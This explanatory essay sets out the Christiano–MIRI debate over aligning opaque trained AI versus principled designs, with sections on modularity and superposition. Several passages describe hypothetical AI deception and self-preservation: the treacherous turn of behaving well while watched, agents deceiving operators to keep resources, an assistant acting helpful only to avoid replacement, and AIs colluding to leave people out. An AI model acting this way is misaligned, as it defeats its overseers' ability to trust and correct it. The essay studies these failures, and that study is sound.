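# Whether alignment methods can work for AI systems that do not come apart into understandable pieces

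## What the two sides disagree about

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what the people it works for want. Researchers have long disagreed about what kind of AI to try this with. The researcher Paul Christiano wants to start with the AI that developers build anyway, whose inner reasoning nobody designed, and find ways to train it to have the right goals. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, have held that a powerful system of that kind will most likely end up with goals of its own, and that safe AI has to use reasoning its designers understand.

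Readers need some idea of how developers make AI systems today to understand the disagreement, because the process has little in common with writing a program.

### How training works

A neural network is a long calculation done in layers. In a language model, a piece of text goes in as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own set of numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule such as replacing every negative result with zero, and passes the output to the next layer. The last layer gives a probability for each word that might come next.

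The weights start out random, so at the beginning the predictions are worthless. Developers run the network on an example, say a sentence with its last word hidden, and compute the loss, a number that measures how far off the prediction was. Calculus then gives a slope for each weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent, the training procedure behind almost all current AI, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

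new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

If a weight is 0.50, its slope is 0.2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.498. One step changes very little, but the procedure adjusts all the weights at once, many billions of them in a large model, and repeats this many times on an enormous quantity of text. Developers usually then continue training with other scores, such as one based on how well people like the model's answers or one based on whether the code it writes runs.

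Developers choose the layout of the network, the examples and the score, but they do not choose the weights, which hold whatever the network has learned. The score depends only on the network's answers, so it does not determine how the network gets them. If two networks do equally well on a set of additions, one may have learned to add while the other has stored the answers. Anyone who has the model can print out every weight, but there is no account of what the weights do like the one a programmer could give for an ordinary program. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, describe mainstream machine learning models as tending to be uninterpretable because their operators have no good idea of how the models reason internally.

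A network that shares its developers' aims and a network that behaves well for some other reason can get the same test score. This difference matters a good deal for a system that makes plans and acts on them, but hardly at all for a spam filter.

### What counts as aligned

Some researchers define "alignment" more strictly than others. Rice and Manheim call a system aligned if it produces all and only the outcomes its creators want. Christiano's standard is less strict and depends on what the system is trying to do. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, from August 2019, he described the failure he worries about as one in which people set out to build an AI that does what they want and it "wasn't even trying to do what we want". By that standard, an assistant that books the wrong flight because it misread a date is still aligned, while one that books a more expensive flight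 because training taught it to chase commissions is not, even if the trip goes perfectly.

Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher who wrote up the dispute, also defined alignment by what a system pursues. Under Taylor's definition, an AI is aligned if it pursues some combination of different people's values and does not significantly pursue other values that could affect humanity's long-term future. The definition does not cover competence, so it excludes many of the things that go wrong with AI in practice. Good test results alone cannot settle whether an AI is aligned in this sense.

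### Taylor's question

Taylor's post on whether "messy" AI can be aligned appeared in early 2017. In its newsletter of 16 February that year, MIRI described the post as outlining why its researchers and Christiano, then at OpenAI, were pursuing different research directions.

MIRI was by then old for an organisation in such a young field. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it was founded on 27 July 2000 and was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until January 2013, when it took its present name and narrowed its work to technical research. Taylor used "the MIRI view" to mean the views of three people there: Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, Nate Soares, its executive director in 2017, and the researcher Benya Fallenstein. Taylor kept the phrase in quotation marks because others at MIRI held different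 views.

The caution was reasonable, and MIRI never ignored machine learning. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed eight research areas, all about keeping learning systems in line with their operators' interests as the systems grow more capable. Taylor, writing while at MIRI, found the intuitions on both sides at least somewhat compelling and was still somewhat optimistic about Christiano's approach.

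The post discusses whether research should try to align messy AI with human values or develop principled AI instead. Messy AI comes out of a search such as gradient descent, or out of brute-force trial of many programs, and its makers did not design its inner reasoning. Principled AI does its important reasoning with algorithms its designers understand. Taylor's model for such algorithms was Bayesian probability theory, which gives exact rules for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief.

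Game-playing programs show the difference on a small scale. Minimax, a classic method for games like chess, searches ahead through the possible moves and picks the one that leads to the best outcome if the opponent always replies as strongly as possible. If a minimax program moves its knight, people can explain why by looking at the positions it examined and the values it gave them. A network that has learned from millions of games to propose a move directly may play better, but when asked why it chose a move, its makers can only point to its weights and training.

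Nobody has a theory of general intelligence comparable to minimax, and MIRI set out to find one, calling the work "highly reliable agent design". *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* gives the aim as knowing how to design agents that reason well and behave as intended, even in situations their programmers did not foresee. *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* was written by the head of technical AI safety research at the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder that had given MIRI a grant. It says MIRI wanted a complete and principled description of how a system should reason and decide, even if it was far too slow to run. One missing piece was a theory of "logical uncertainty", meaning how to assign probabilities to statements that already follow from what one believes but would take too long to work out, such as whether some very large number is prime.

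The messy and principled categories overlap somewhat, since a principled design could contain trained networks as components if its designers kept them weak enough. Understanding a system is also not enough to align it, because a planner that its designers understand completely still needs the right goal. Readers of Taylor's post soon objected that the choice was false, because what matters is how much anyone can prove about an algorithm, wherever it came from. The discussion arrived at a better version of the question, which was whether researchers should work out aligned versions of the algorithms that the rest of the field uses or make their own.

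### Why cost comes into it

According to the summary of the 2019 interview, Christiano cares more than MIRI does about making aligned AI competitive, meaning nearly as capable and as cheap as the unaligned AI that others could build. MIRI was readier to settle for an AI with very narrow capabilities. This dispute would matter much less if the whole world were willing to wait for principled AI, but it may not be. If an aligned system needed ten times the computing power of an unaligned one to do the same work, some developer who doubted the danger or was in a hurry would build the unaligned one, and the existence of a safe design would not help much.

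MIRI therefore needs a single design that is aligned and strong enough to be useful, while Christiano wants a general recipe that would produce, for every capable system people could build, an aligned counterpart that is about as good. Taylor thought that if Christiano's project turned out to be hopeless, the reason would probably be that converting arbitrary AI systems into good ones is far harder than finding one good system. Christiano has since told AI Impacts that it would not necessarily be damning if no recipe worked in every case, as long as one worked nearly all the time.

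### What both sides accept

Neither side thinks that AI will turn out well without effort. Taylor listed four premises that Christiano and MIRI share.

Weak orthogonality is the claim that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, however silly, and that a mind picked at random would have values far from human ones. The standard example is a brilliant planner whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals require similar means, and that advanced agents will therefore by default try to gain resources and, where it helps, deceive their operators. The paperclip maker could use money and electricity, and would have good reason to seem harmless to anyone who could switch it off. Researchers call it a treacherous turn when an agent behaves well while it is weak or watched, then pursues other goals once it is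 safe to do so.

The other two premises are about goals that people write down. Edge instantiation means that the best possible score on a sensible-looking objective usually belongs to a strange outcome that nobody wanted. For example, a hospital system told to minimise reported pain does best by keeping every patient unconscious. Patch resistance means that a rule against one particular failure does not fix the underlying fault. If the hospital system is forbidden to sedate people without cause, it may instead make patients afraid to complain.

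Together, the premises count against building powerful AI and just fixing problems as they turn up, because a fix may only move the problem elsewhere, and a system that understands its situation has a motive to hide the problem.

The two sides could accept the same four premises and still differ widely over how much danger followed from them. When AI Impacts asked Christiano in 2019 how likely it was that alignment posed a non-trivial problem at all, he put the odds at about two to one. He guessed that alignment failures would make the future about 10% worse in expectation. He expected that figure to be lower than that of anyone at MIRI and higher than that of almost everyone else in the world, and he warned that all his numbers were very made up.

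### The dispute since then

The two sides discussed their disagreement without settling it. In the same interview, Christiano said that he and MIRI had debated why aligning prosaic AI (powerful AI built by scaling up known learning methods, without new insight into how intelligence works) should be so hard, and had made little progress. MIRI later published transcripts of further discussions between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Meanwhile, MIRI's leaders came to think that their own chances of success were poor too. According to an undated commentary, *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, they put the probability of catastrophe at around 99% and want research towards artificial general intelligence to stop.

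AI development went ahead before Taylor's question was answered. In late 2026, the most capable AI systems are all messy, and no system with a principled design is nearly as capable. Taylor asked about a future technology, but the question now applies to systems in daily use.

Much of the disagreement is about three questions that researchers can investigate. The first is whether someone could explain what a trained system does by dividing it into parts and describing each part separately. The second is whether alignment requires this, or whether training can give a system the right goals while its reasoning stays opaque. The third is whether anyone could tell if a developer had succeeded in aligning an opaque system.

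## What it means for an AI system to be hard to decompose

To decompose a trained system, as the term is used here, is to divide it into parts that people can describe separately, with descriptions that together account for what the whole system does. An arbitrary division, such as sorting a network's neurons into two groups, is easy to make but does not by itself meet these conditions.

### Simon's building

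In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the social scientist Herbert Simon worked out when the parts of a system can be studied separately by comparing the interactions within parts with the interactions between them. The molecules in a thin gas barely affect one another, so a physicist can treat each one as if it were alone. Simon called such a system decomposable. He called a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions between its parts are weak but too strong to ignore.

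Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well, though not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperature at first varies widely from cubicle to cubicle, then after several hours the cubicles within each room will have nearly the same temperature, while the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days the whole building will have almost the same temperature.

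Over a short period, each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others, and over a long period the others affect it only through their overall temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough.

The exact definition uses a table in which the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j for each degree of difference between them. If the cubicles of each room are listed next to one another, the large numbers all fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is below some small limit, ε. A system is modular if its table looks like this, but modularity is a matter of degree because someone has to choose ε. Real systems may also fit this pattern only in part. Simon noted that in an economy most goods depend heavily on only a few others, but consumers have strong links to nearly every industry.

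Very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, yet Simon thought that many natural systems are. He explained this with a story about two watchmakers whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. When the phone rings, one has to start the watch again, while the other loses only a little work because he builds stable sub-assemblies of about ten pieces. With a 1% chance of interruption as each part is added, the first watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. Systems that grow in stages out of stable pieces should therefore tend to be nearly decomposable.

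Simon's watchmaker story probably does not apply to neural networks. Gradient descent starts with a complete network and adjusts all its weights at once, so it does not assemble finished pieces as the successful watchmaker does. Simon's argument gives no strong reason either to expect modules in a trained network or to rule them out.

### Putting a number on it

A system might have four units that form two pairs. The link inside each pair has weight 1.0. Each unit is also linked to both units of the other pair, and these four links each have weight 0.1.

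share of weight that crosses = 0.4 / (2.0 + 0.4) = 17%

If all six links have weight 1.0, the share is 4.0 / 6.0, or 67%, and there is no longer any reason to divide the units this way rather than another.

The share of weight between groups is a poor measure on its own, because it falls to zero if all four units go into one group. In *Modularity and community structure in networks*, the physicist M. E. J. Newman addressed this by comparing a division with what would be expected by chance. If the links at unit i have a total weight of kᵢ, those at unit j have kⱼ, and all the links in the network add up to m, then the weight expected between the two units is kᵢkⱼ/2m. Modularity is the share of weight inside the groups minus the share expected there by chance, so putting every unit into one group gives zero. In the example, the share expected inside the pairs is 50%. The first network has 83%,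 for a modularity of 0.33, and the network with equal weights has 33%, for a modularity of −0.17.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) applied a similar measure to neural networks in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They treated neurons as units and the size of each weight, ignoring its sign, as the strength of a link. For each group of neurons, they divided the weight leaving the group by all the weight attached to its neurons, then added up the results for all the groups. For the pairs above, this division gives the same 17% and 67%. Uneven weights produce some clustering by chance, so they also compared each trained network with copies whose weights were shuffled within each layer.

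### Five meanings

Dense connections are only one obstacle to taking a system apart. People who call an AI system hard to decompose may mean any of the following:

- Its parts have dense connections, so that everything affects everything else about equally, as in the four units with equal weights.
- Its features share neurons. A feature is a property of the input or of the network's computation that the network represents, such as the fact that a text is in French. If the same neuron responds to French, to dates and to legal language, a list of neurons is not a list of features.
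- The properties that matter for safety match no part. A company may always deliver late although no single department is slow, and a network might deceive people without having a component for deception.
- Nobody designed its reasoning. The designers of the Go program AlphaGo understood the search it made through possible moves, which is top-level reasoning. They did not by default understand how the trained network inside it came to favour one move over another, which is subsystem reasoning.
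- Its tasks do not split into smaller tasks that people or machines could do and check separately.

A task can be split up if someone can tell that one part is right before the rest is finished. Herbert Simon illustrates this with a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can work on the same ten dials one at a time and will need about 500.

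MIRI is concerned about reasoning that nobody designed. This concern would remain even if training happened to produce a cleanly modular network, with one module that made plans and another that stored facts. Nobody would have designed how the planning module planned, or would know by default what it was planning for.

Christiano assumes that AI systems will reason in ways nobody designed. He sees reasons to expect the details of good reasoning to be as messy as biology, and the success of deep learning supports that view. His proposals depend much more on whether tasks can be split up than on whether a model's weights can be separated into understandable parts, because they have people oversee capable AI with the help of other AI systems, each of which handles a piece of the work.

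Dense connections and shared neurons therefore matter to both sides only indirectly, because they affect how much researchers can work out about a messy system after training, and so whether subsystem reasoning has to stay mysterious. Properties without a location are a problem for finding bad goals by looking inside a system. In its summary of the 2019 interview, AI Impacts described many of the disagreements between Christiano and MIRI as messy and not yet precise. An argument that switches between these five meanings is unlikely to clarify them.

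### Modularity depends on the coordinates

A network can get a low modularity score because of how it is described, even if its computation separates perfectly into independent parts. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the ideal case as two modules side by side, each with its own inputs and outputs. In the smallest version, there are two channels, each with one hidden unit that copies the channel's input to its output. No weight connects the two channels, and the matrices of weights into the hidden units (W) and out of them (V) both equal the identity matrix I, which leaves every number unchanged.

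Now rotate the hidden units by 45 degrees. Each of them takes in a mixture of the two inputs:

h₁ = 0.71x₁ − 0.71x₂

h₂ = 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂

The outgoing weights undo the mixing:

y₁ = 0.71h₁ + 0.71h₂

y₂ = −0.71h₁ + 0.71h₂

In matrix notation, W = R and V = Rᵀ, the transpose of R, which reverses the rotation. If the inputs are 1 and 3, the hidden units hold −1.41 and 2.83, and the outputs are 1 and 3 again. The two networks give the same outputs for every input. But each hidden unit now has equally strong links to both channels, so whichever channel it is assigned to, half its weight is on links to the other one.

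*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model, to show that a model's coordinates can be arbitrary. Applying an invertible matrix M to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that follow produces an identical model with completely different coordinates.

Nonlinear neurons remove most of this freedom. Suppose each hidden unit replaces negative numbers with zero, as in the networks of the previous section. The original two-channel network still turns 1 and 3 into 1 and 3. In the rotated network, the −1.41 becomes zero and both outputs are 2, so rotation now changes the function. Reordering the neurons, or scaling one up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor, still leaves the function unchanged, but neither mixes the channels.

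Elhage and colleagues call the coordinates a privileged basis when something in the architecture, such as this rule about negative numbers, makes them special. Features then tend somewhat to line up with single neurons, though they need not. Some parts of large language models have no privileged basis. These models are usually transformers, which have a residual stream, a list of numbers whose values every layer reads and adds to. There is no reason to expect any one position in that list to mean anything in particular.

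Researchers can look for better coordinates for describing a network's activity before they measure its modularity. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) chose directions that should interact with as few others as possible, which helped with small networks but not much with language models. The weak result on language models is hard to interpret, because they may have no modular description or the method may have missed it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* and concluded that neurons, attention heads (the components that move information between words) and layers are not natural units for taking a network apart. They also found no solid theory of what the right units would be.

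### Three features in two neurons

Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are called "polysemantic". The hidden units of the rotated network are a mild case, which a change of coordinates fixes because there are only two features for two neurons. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, is harder to undo because no rotation can give each feature its own neuron. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that superposition may cause some polysemantic neurons, but that the two are not the same.

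*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two neurons have to represent red, green and blue. Red gets the direction (1, 0), green gets (−0.5, 0.87) and blue gets (−0.5, −0.87), which places the three directions 120 degrees apart. Neither neuron stands for a single colour, because the first goes up for red and down for both green and blue, while the second goes up for green and down for blue.

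To measure how much red is present, the next layer multiplies each of the two neurons' values by red's matching coordinate and adds the results. It does the same for green and blue, then replaces any negative sums with zero.

| Colours present at full strength | Values of the two neurons | Red reading | Green reading | Blue reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
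| Red, green and blue | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one colour is present, the answer is exact. When two are present, the right colours show up at half strength. When all three are present at full strength, they cancel out, so white gives the same two values as black. Likewise, a medium salmon (full red with two thirds each of green and blue) gives the same two values as a dark red (one third red with no green or blue). The scheme works only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at the same time. If at most two colours are ever present, the two values are enough to identify the mixture.

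Networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions without being designed to. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features, some more important than others, in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, arranged in two pairs that each pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

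Larger networks can represent far more features. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. The main limit is on how many features can be active at once. For features that are either on or off, and for certain evenly spread sets of directions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that a network with n neurons can always pick out the active features if their number stays below roughly the square root of n, which is on the order of a hundred for 10,000 neurons. If the active features occur at random, the network can nearly always pick out many more.

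A network in superposition can still have parts. Elhage and colleagues call a network's activations decomposable if they break down into features whose meaning does not depend on what the other features are doing, and features that share neurons can meet that standard. Researchers then have to look for directions rather than individual neurons. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), rare features are the natural candidates for sharing, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. But a feature that matters only in an emergency is bound to be rare, and gradient descent takes no account of safety unless it affects the training score, so such a feature may end up sharing neurons even though it is safety-critical.

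### A modular system can still be opaque

Filan and colleagues hope that modularity will make networks more transparent, because people could study each module and combine what they learned. Transparency concerns what people can know about a system. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or for other practical goals such as controlling it. Modularity may help people understand a network in this sense, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

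An interpreting service could consist of three separately trained networks. One turns speech into text, one translates the text and one reads the translation aloud. Only text passes between them, so the service is about as modular as a system can be. If the translation is insulting, people can read the text at each step to find out which network was responsible. They still cannot tell why that network produced the insult, because it is as opaque as any other large network.

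Modules in a network's wiring may not correspond to separate functions. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built networks from two densely connected halves that had to communicate to solve a task. The halves specialised only when extremely few links connected them, and with even a moderate number their functions became entangled. In a later version of the work, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), they found that specialisation also required an environment whose features were meaningfully separable. These were toy networks, but they show that finding two clusters of weights does not establish that each has its own function.

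A system can also be dense but easy to predict. If someone knocked down all the inner walls of Simon's building, heat would flow freely between all its parts and there would be no rooms left to study separately. But the temperature would be easier to predict, because the whole building would soon settle at its average temperature, which a single thermometer could measure.

A neural network with many connected parts can sometimes be reduced to a much smaller calculation. A fully connected network with 1,000 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, one output and no nonlinear functions has about two million weights. Multiplying the layers together reduces these to 1,000 numbers, one for each input, which give the exact output for any input, even one nobody has tried.

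## MIRI's case for building AI from parts its designers understand

MIRI's case depends on where a system does its planning. Most AI systems combine top-level reasoning, which their designers understand, with subsystem reasoning, which the designers do not understand by default, but the proportions vary greatly between systems.

### Four places to find reasoning

AlphaGo relied mostly on top-level reasoning. Its search played out sequences of moves and spent most of its time on the promising ones, and in training the program improved by playing against itself. The opaque network inside it did useful work and may have predicted the consequences of moves in its own way, but Taylor judged that search and self-play explained most of the program's strength.

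Deep Q-learning, a method for training programs to play video games, leaves more to the network. For each possible action, the network estimates the total score that will follow, and training pushes each estimate towards a target:

target = points earned now + (discount × best estimate for the next situation)

If an action earns 1 point, the discount is 0.9 and the best estimate for the next situation is 10, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the network's estimate was 8, gradient descent raises it a little. Designers understand this rule, but it does not determine how the network computes its estimates, and any foresight about the game has to be in that computation.

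Taylor's strangest example is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that no computer could run in full. It considers every program that might have produced the data so far, drops those that predict wrongly, and gives shorter programs more weight, with each extra bit of length halving a program's weight. This top-level reasoning can be described in a paragraph. But some fairly short programs simulate universes, and some of those universes could contain intelligent beings. If these beings worked out that somebody was using their universe to make predictions, they could predict correctly for a long time to keep their weight, and then mislead the user when it suited them. Taylor thought such reasoners would come to dominate the predictions.

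Genetic selection is closer to what people do in practice. A designer could breed game-playing programs by keeping the ones with high scores and combining their code. The designer would understand how the programs were bred but not how they work, and Taylor expected that with enough computing power, the programs' own reasoning would overwhelm the breeding process.

Today's language-model agents are much more like the bred programs than like AlphaGo. Their developers understand the training procedure and the loop that connects the model to its tools, but almost everything that looks like planning happens inside the network or in notes the network writes for itself.

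### The argument in five steps

People are good at consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions by predicting which of them will bring about a goal. They make plans that take months, anticipate what other people will do, and acquire money or skills because these will be useful later. In MIRI's vocabulary, a "pivotal act" is an action with effects large enough to settle how the arrival of advanced AI turns out, such as stopping anyone else from building a dangerous system. Taylor stated MIRI's main concern like this:

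1. The first AI systems capable of a pivotal act will be good at consequentialist reasoning.
2. The default path of AI development will not put that reasoning at the top level.
3. On the default path, therefore, the reasoning will be in a subsystem that the designers do not understand.
4. Reasoning of this kind will probably come with a more or less random goal, which will not match human interests.
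5. The default path therefore leads to powerful AI with the wrong goals, and so to catastrophe.

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor had prompted the write-up, accepted only one step without reservation, which was that if a system contains good planning and that planning is not at the top level, it must be in a subsystem. The other four steps are open to doubt. Someone who gave each of them an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument a 41% chance, which is far from proof but still a very serious risk.

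Cotton-Barratt was most sceptical that the first systems capable of a pivotal act would be good planners in general. He thought they might reason about consequences only within some domain, as AlphaGo reasons about moves on a board without any representation of the physical world. Controlling a system's scope would then be worthwhile, though some domains are broad enough for a misbehaving system to do great harm. Taylor also had doubts, and saw the issue as one of competition. People could do the planning themselves and use AI only as a tool, but this would take a lot of human labour and produce worse plans than a superhuman planner would.

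Developers have since put most of their effort into general-purpose systems. Taylor's 2017 list of things that people could reason about and AI could not included writing computer programs, which language models now do routinely. The premise looks more plausible than it did when Cotton-Barratt questioned it, although it is a claim about what the first very powerful systems will be like, not what they must be like.

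Cotton-Barratt and Taylor could each imagine the default path either leaving planning opaque or keeping it understandable. In MIRI's favour, nobody had a theory of good reasoning, and theory usually lags behind practice. On the other side, AlphaGo's search already handled a small part of the problem of logical uncertainty by estimating the outcome of calculations too long to finish, and its designers had achieved this without a formal theory. Later algorithms might have extended the same method, with designers' understanding roughly keeping up.

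In *What just happened?* (2026), a history of the field, Richard Ngo, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, observes that AI has come much closer to general intelligence while its builders have learned nothing fundamentally new about intelligence. Ngo counts this as a vindication of Christiano, who had taken the possibility seriously early on. MIRI's second step also predicts exactly this outcome.

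### Where the goals come from

The argument depends mostly on the claim about random goals, which Cotton-Barratt was unsure about. Training selects for good performance, so one might expect it to push a system's goal towards something reasonable. But the Solomonoff example surprised Cotton-Barratt, who became less sure of this.

Taylor answered that selection constrains goals only weakly, because very different goals can lead to the same behaviour. For example, one assistant in training might want to help its users while another wants to stay in operation. If both understand that unhelpful assistants get replaced, both give helpful answers and earn the same score, so training does not favour either. Taylor still thought it plausible, though not likely, that an agent's goal would match its task if the agent's survival depended directly on how well it did the task.

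"Random" may be too strong a word for the goals that training produces. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares expects trained minds to care about things that correlated with the training signal, in weird and specific ways, much as evolution left people with a taste for ice cream. Such goals would have some relation to what the developers wanted, so the dispute is about how far off they would be and whether being close is good enough once a system is very powerful.

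Some evidence points away from MIRI's view. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), one researcher's overview of the field, says that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, on several measures that include following their developers' written specifications. It also says that this improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes. If training gave capable systems random goals, good behaviour would be unlikely to increase with capability unless the models were behaving well for some other reason. Soares thinks they may be, because a model that answers moral questions convincingly has shown that it can predict what people want to hear, which is useful for almost any goal. The measurements therefore count against crude versions of the premise, such as one in which more capable models stop cooperating, but much less against MIRI's version.

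Cotton-Barratt also noted that the last step needs an extra assumption, that the system is strong enough for its wrong goals to lead to catastrophe. Taylor replied that a system able to perform a pivotal act would already have enormous power. But instead of one system with such power, there could be many systems, each with a different wrong goal. Cotton-Barratt did not think catastrophe was certain in that case, though the situation would be far from comfortable. Acts that stabilise the world might also become possible before acts that destroy it. Taylor worried that many systems would find ways to cooperate with one another and leave people out. Several companies are now training systems of similar strength, so Cotton-Barratt's picture of many systems fits the present better than that of a single system.

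### Soares and the short description

Taylor at first took MIRI to believe that good reasoning has a small core which AI developers would need in order to build capable systems. Soares corrected this. He did think that good consequentialist reasoning has a short description, but he expected that developers could build highly capable systems without knowing it. His point was that people who knew it would be better placed to build systems that reason in "transparent boxes rather than black boxes". He wrote that he would have been less worried if he had thought that capability required this understanding, presumably because nobody could then reach dangerous AI without learning how it worked.

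Something has a "short description" in this sense if its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, is low. A program of a few lines can print the first million digits of pi, so the digits have low complexity even though they look random. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Soares was betting that good reasoning, like the digits of pi, has a short description.

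Another reader of Taylor's post expected the opposite. This reader was confident that subsystems would become smarter than the designed parts around them, and expected their reasoning to be "a pile of hacks" with no simple and complete description. In this reader's view, trained systems would win by improving quickly through trial and error, without finding any elegant principle.

Both of them could be right, because a short program can be too slow to use. Minimax takes a few lines to write down, but no computer could use it to search chess to the end, so working chess programs need many shortcuts. Reasoning might likewise have a simple ideal form while every system fast enough to be useful consists mostly of shortcuts. Soares expects a close look at language models to reveal "an incredible mess", so he does not dispute that they contain hacks. But the messier a fast reasoner has to be, the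 less the short description helps. MIRI's remedy works only if somebody finds the description in time and a system built on it runs fast enough that people would want to use it.

The argument about simplicity continued in August 2026 in the comments on an earlier post in Ngo's series, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*. One commenter thought intelligence was too complicated for theories like those of physics. Another suggested that people before Newton or Darwin would have thought the same about motion and life, and argued that a field may look messy only because nobody understands it yet. The reply is a fair warning against giving up early, but its examples are fields that turned out to have simple laws, and the same commenter conceded that some fields have remained complicated.

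### Finding the algorithm behind a confusion

MIRI's programme rested on the view that a puzzle about the mind often stops being confusing once someone works out which algorithm would make a mind puzzled in that way. The favourite example was free will. A creature that decides by imagining several actions and comparing the results will feel that all of them are open to it, whether or not physics determines its choice. Once people see this, the philosophical question becomes much less puzzling, even though nobody has answered it in its original form.

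MIRI thought that mainstream AI researchers rarely resolved their confusion about a problem and instead built systems to handle it for them. For example, a researcher who trains a network to guess which mathematical statements are true gets a useful tool, but still does not know how anyone should reason about statements they have not had time to prove.

MIRI's model of success was minimax. In principle, someone could have discovered it by noticing their own thoughts during a game, such as "if I move there, my opponent will move here, and then I am in trouble." People can follow a minimax program because they can imagine reasoning the same way with more patience. MIRI hoped for something similar for intelligence as a whole. Designers of an AI that assists people might ask how a person would think if they sincerely wanted to help a community of aliens, then write down an idealised version of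 that thinking. They would then have an explanation of why the system acts as it does, which they could check against the code.

MIRI also had the intuition that without such an account it would be strange to believe an AI was aligned, since it is hard to imagine what else could justify the belief. This is the weakest part of the case. Failing to imagine another justification is poor evidence that none exists, and a long record of testing, or tools for reading a network's internals, might provide at least a partial one. MIRI's case also fits awkwardly with the history of AI, in which researchers have often tried to formalise how people do something, and the resulting systems were not always the most capable.

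### The halfway position

MIRI's researchers also considered a design that would need less theory. *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, a page on Arbital, a site where Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas, describes an AI that is made of algorithms people understand and does not extensively modify itself. Its strength could come from sheer computing power, for example from running on one of the world's largest clusters. People would continuously watch its processes and the problems it was working on. Avoiding extensive self-modification would greatly reduce several difficulties, including that of preserving the AI's goals through every change.

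Such a design gives up whatever capability self-improvement would have brought. Nobody knew how much that would be, so it was unclear whether a design of this sort might be the first to reach a decisive level of ability. This was one reason MIRI did not limit its attention to such designs. Good intentions would also not be enough to keep an AI in this category. People cannot rewrite their brains, but they invented calculators to do arithmetic differently from how brains do it. An AI that would prefer to think in some other way might similarly build a tool that does.

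The word "known" is ambiguous. Arbital's example of a known algorithm is something akin to deep learning, and in the discussion below the page Yudkowsky argued that gradient descent does not change an algorithm so much that people lose track of what it is doing. In Taylor's terms, however, gradient descent is known but the reasoning it produces is not. Yudkowsky's answer was to also require that the AI's internal representations be transparent enough for people to monitor its thoughts. Today's large models are trained with a known algorithm but do not meet this requirement.

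Christiano made a different objection. He saw no real difference between an AI that modifies itself and AI systems that help design other AI systems, and he expected AI to take on such design work gradually as research tools improved. He argued that if people could align one year's systems, those systems' role in designing the next year's would not make alignment much harder, and that if people could not, they had already lost. He saw a plan to do AI research without AI's help as another plan to build inefficient systems and persuade the world not to build efficient ones. He thought such plans were doomed unless the world became convinced that the situation was dire.

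Yudkowsky answered that AI systems would become good at designing AI long before they were any help in aligning it. He cited Eurisko, an early program by Douglas Lenat that made some improvements to itself, while Lenat had to solve every problem of control himself. Christiano conceded that AI might help less with alignment than with capability. Tests can show whether a new AI design works, but people may have to judge an alignment method themselves, which is slow and may not work for systems far more capable than they are. He still did not see why this would make AI no help at all with alignment.

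*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* notes that by 2026, developers were starting to use AI to speed up AI development. To follow the known-algorithm plan, a developer would now have to give up a method that competitors use. Yudkowsky had said the plan needed to avoid this situation.

### What the theory was supposed to do

Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave the most detailed outside criticism in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. Dewey agreed that a mistake in the design of an advanced AI could be catastrophic and that the existing theories were unsatisfying. But Dewey gave the work only about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, even if it reached maturity and little other alignment research took place. Allowing for other research, Dewey lowered the estimate to around 10%.

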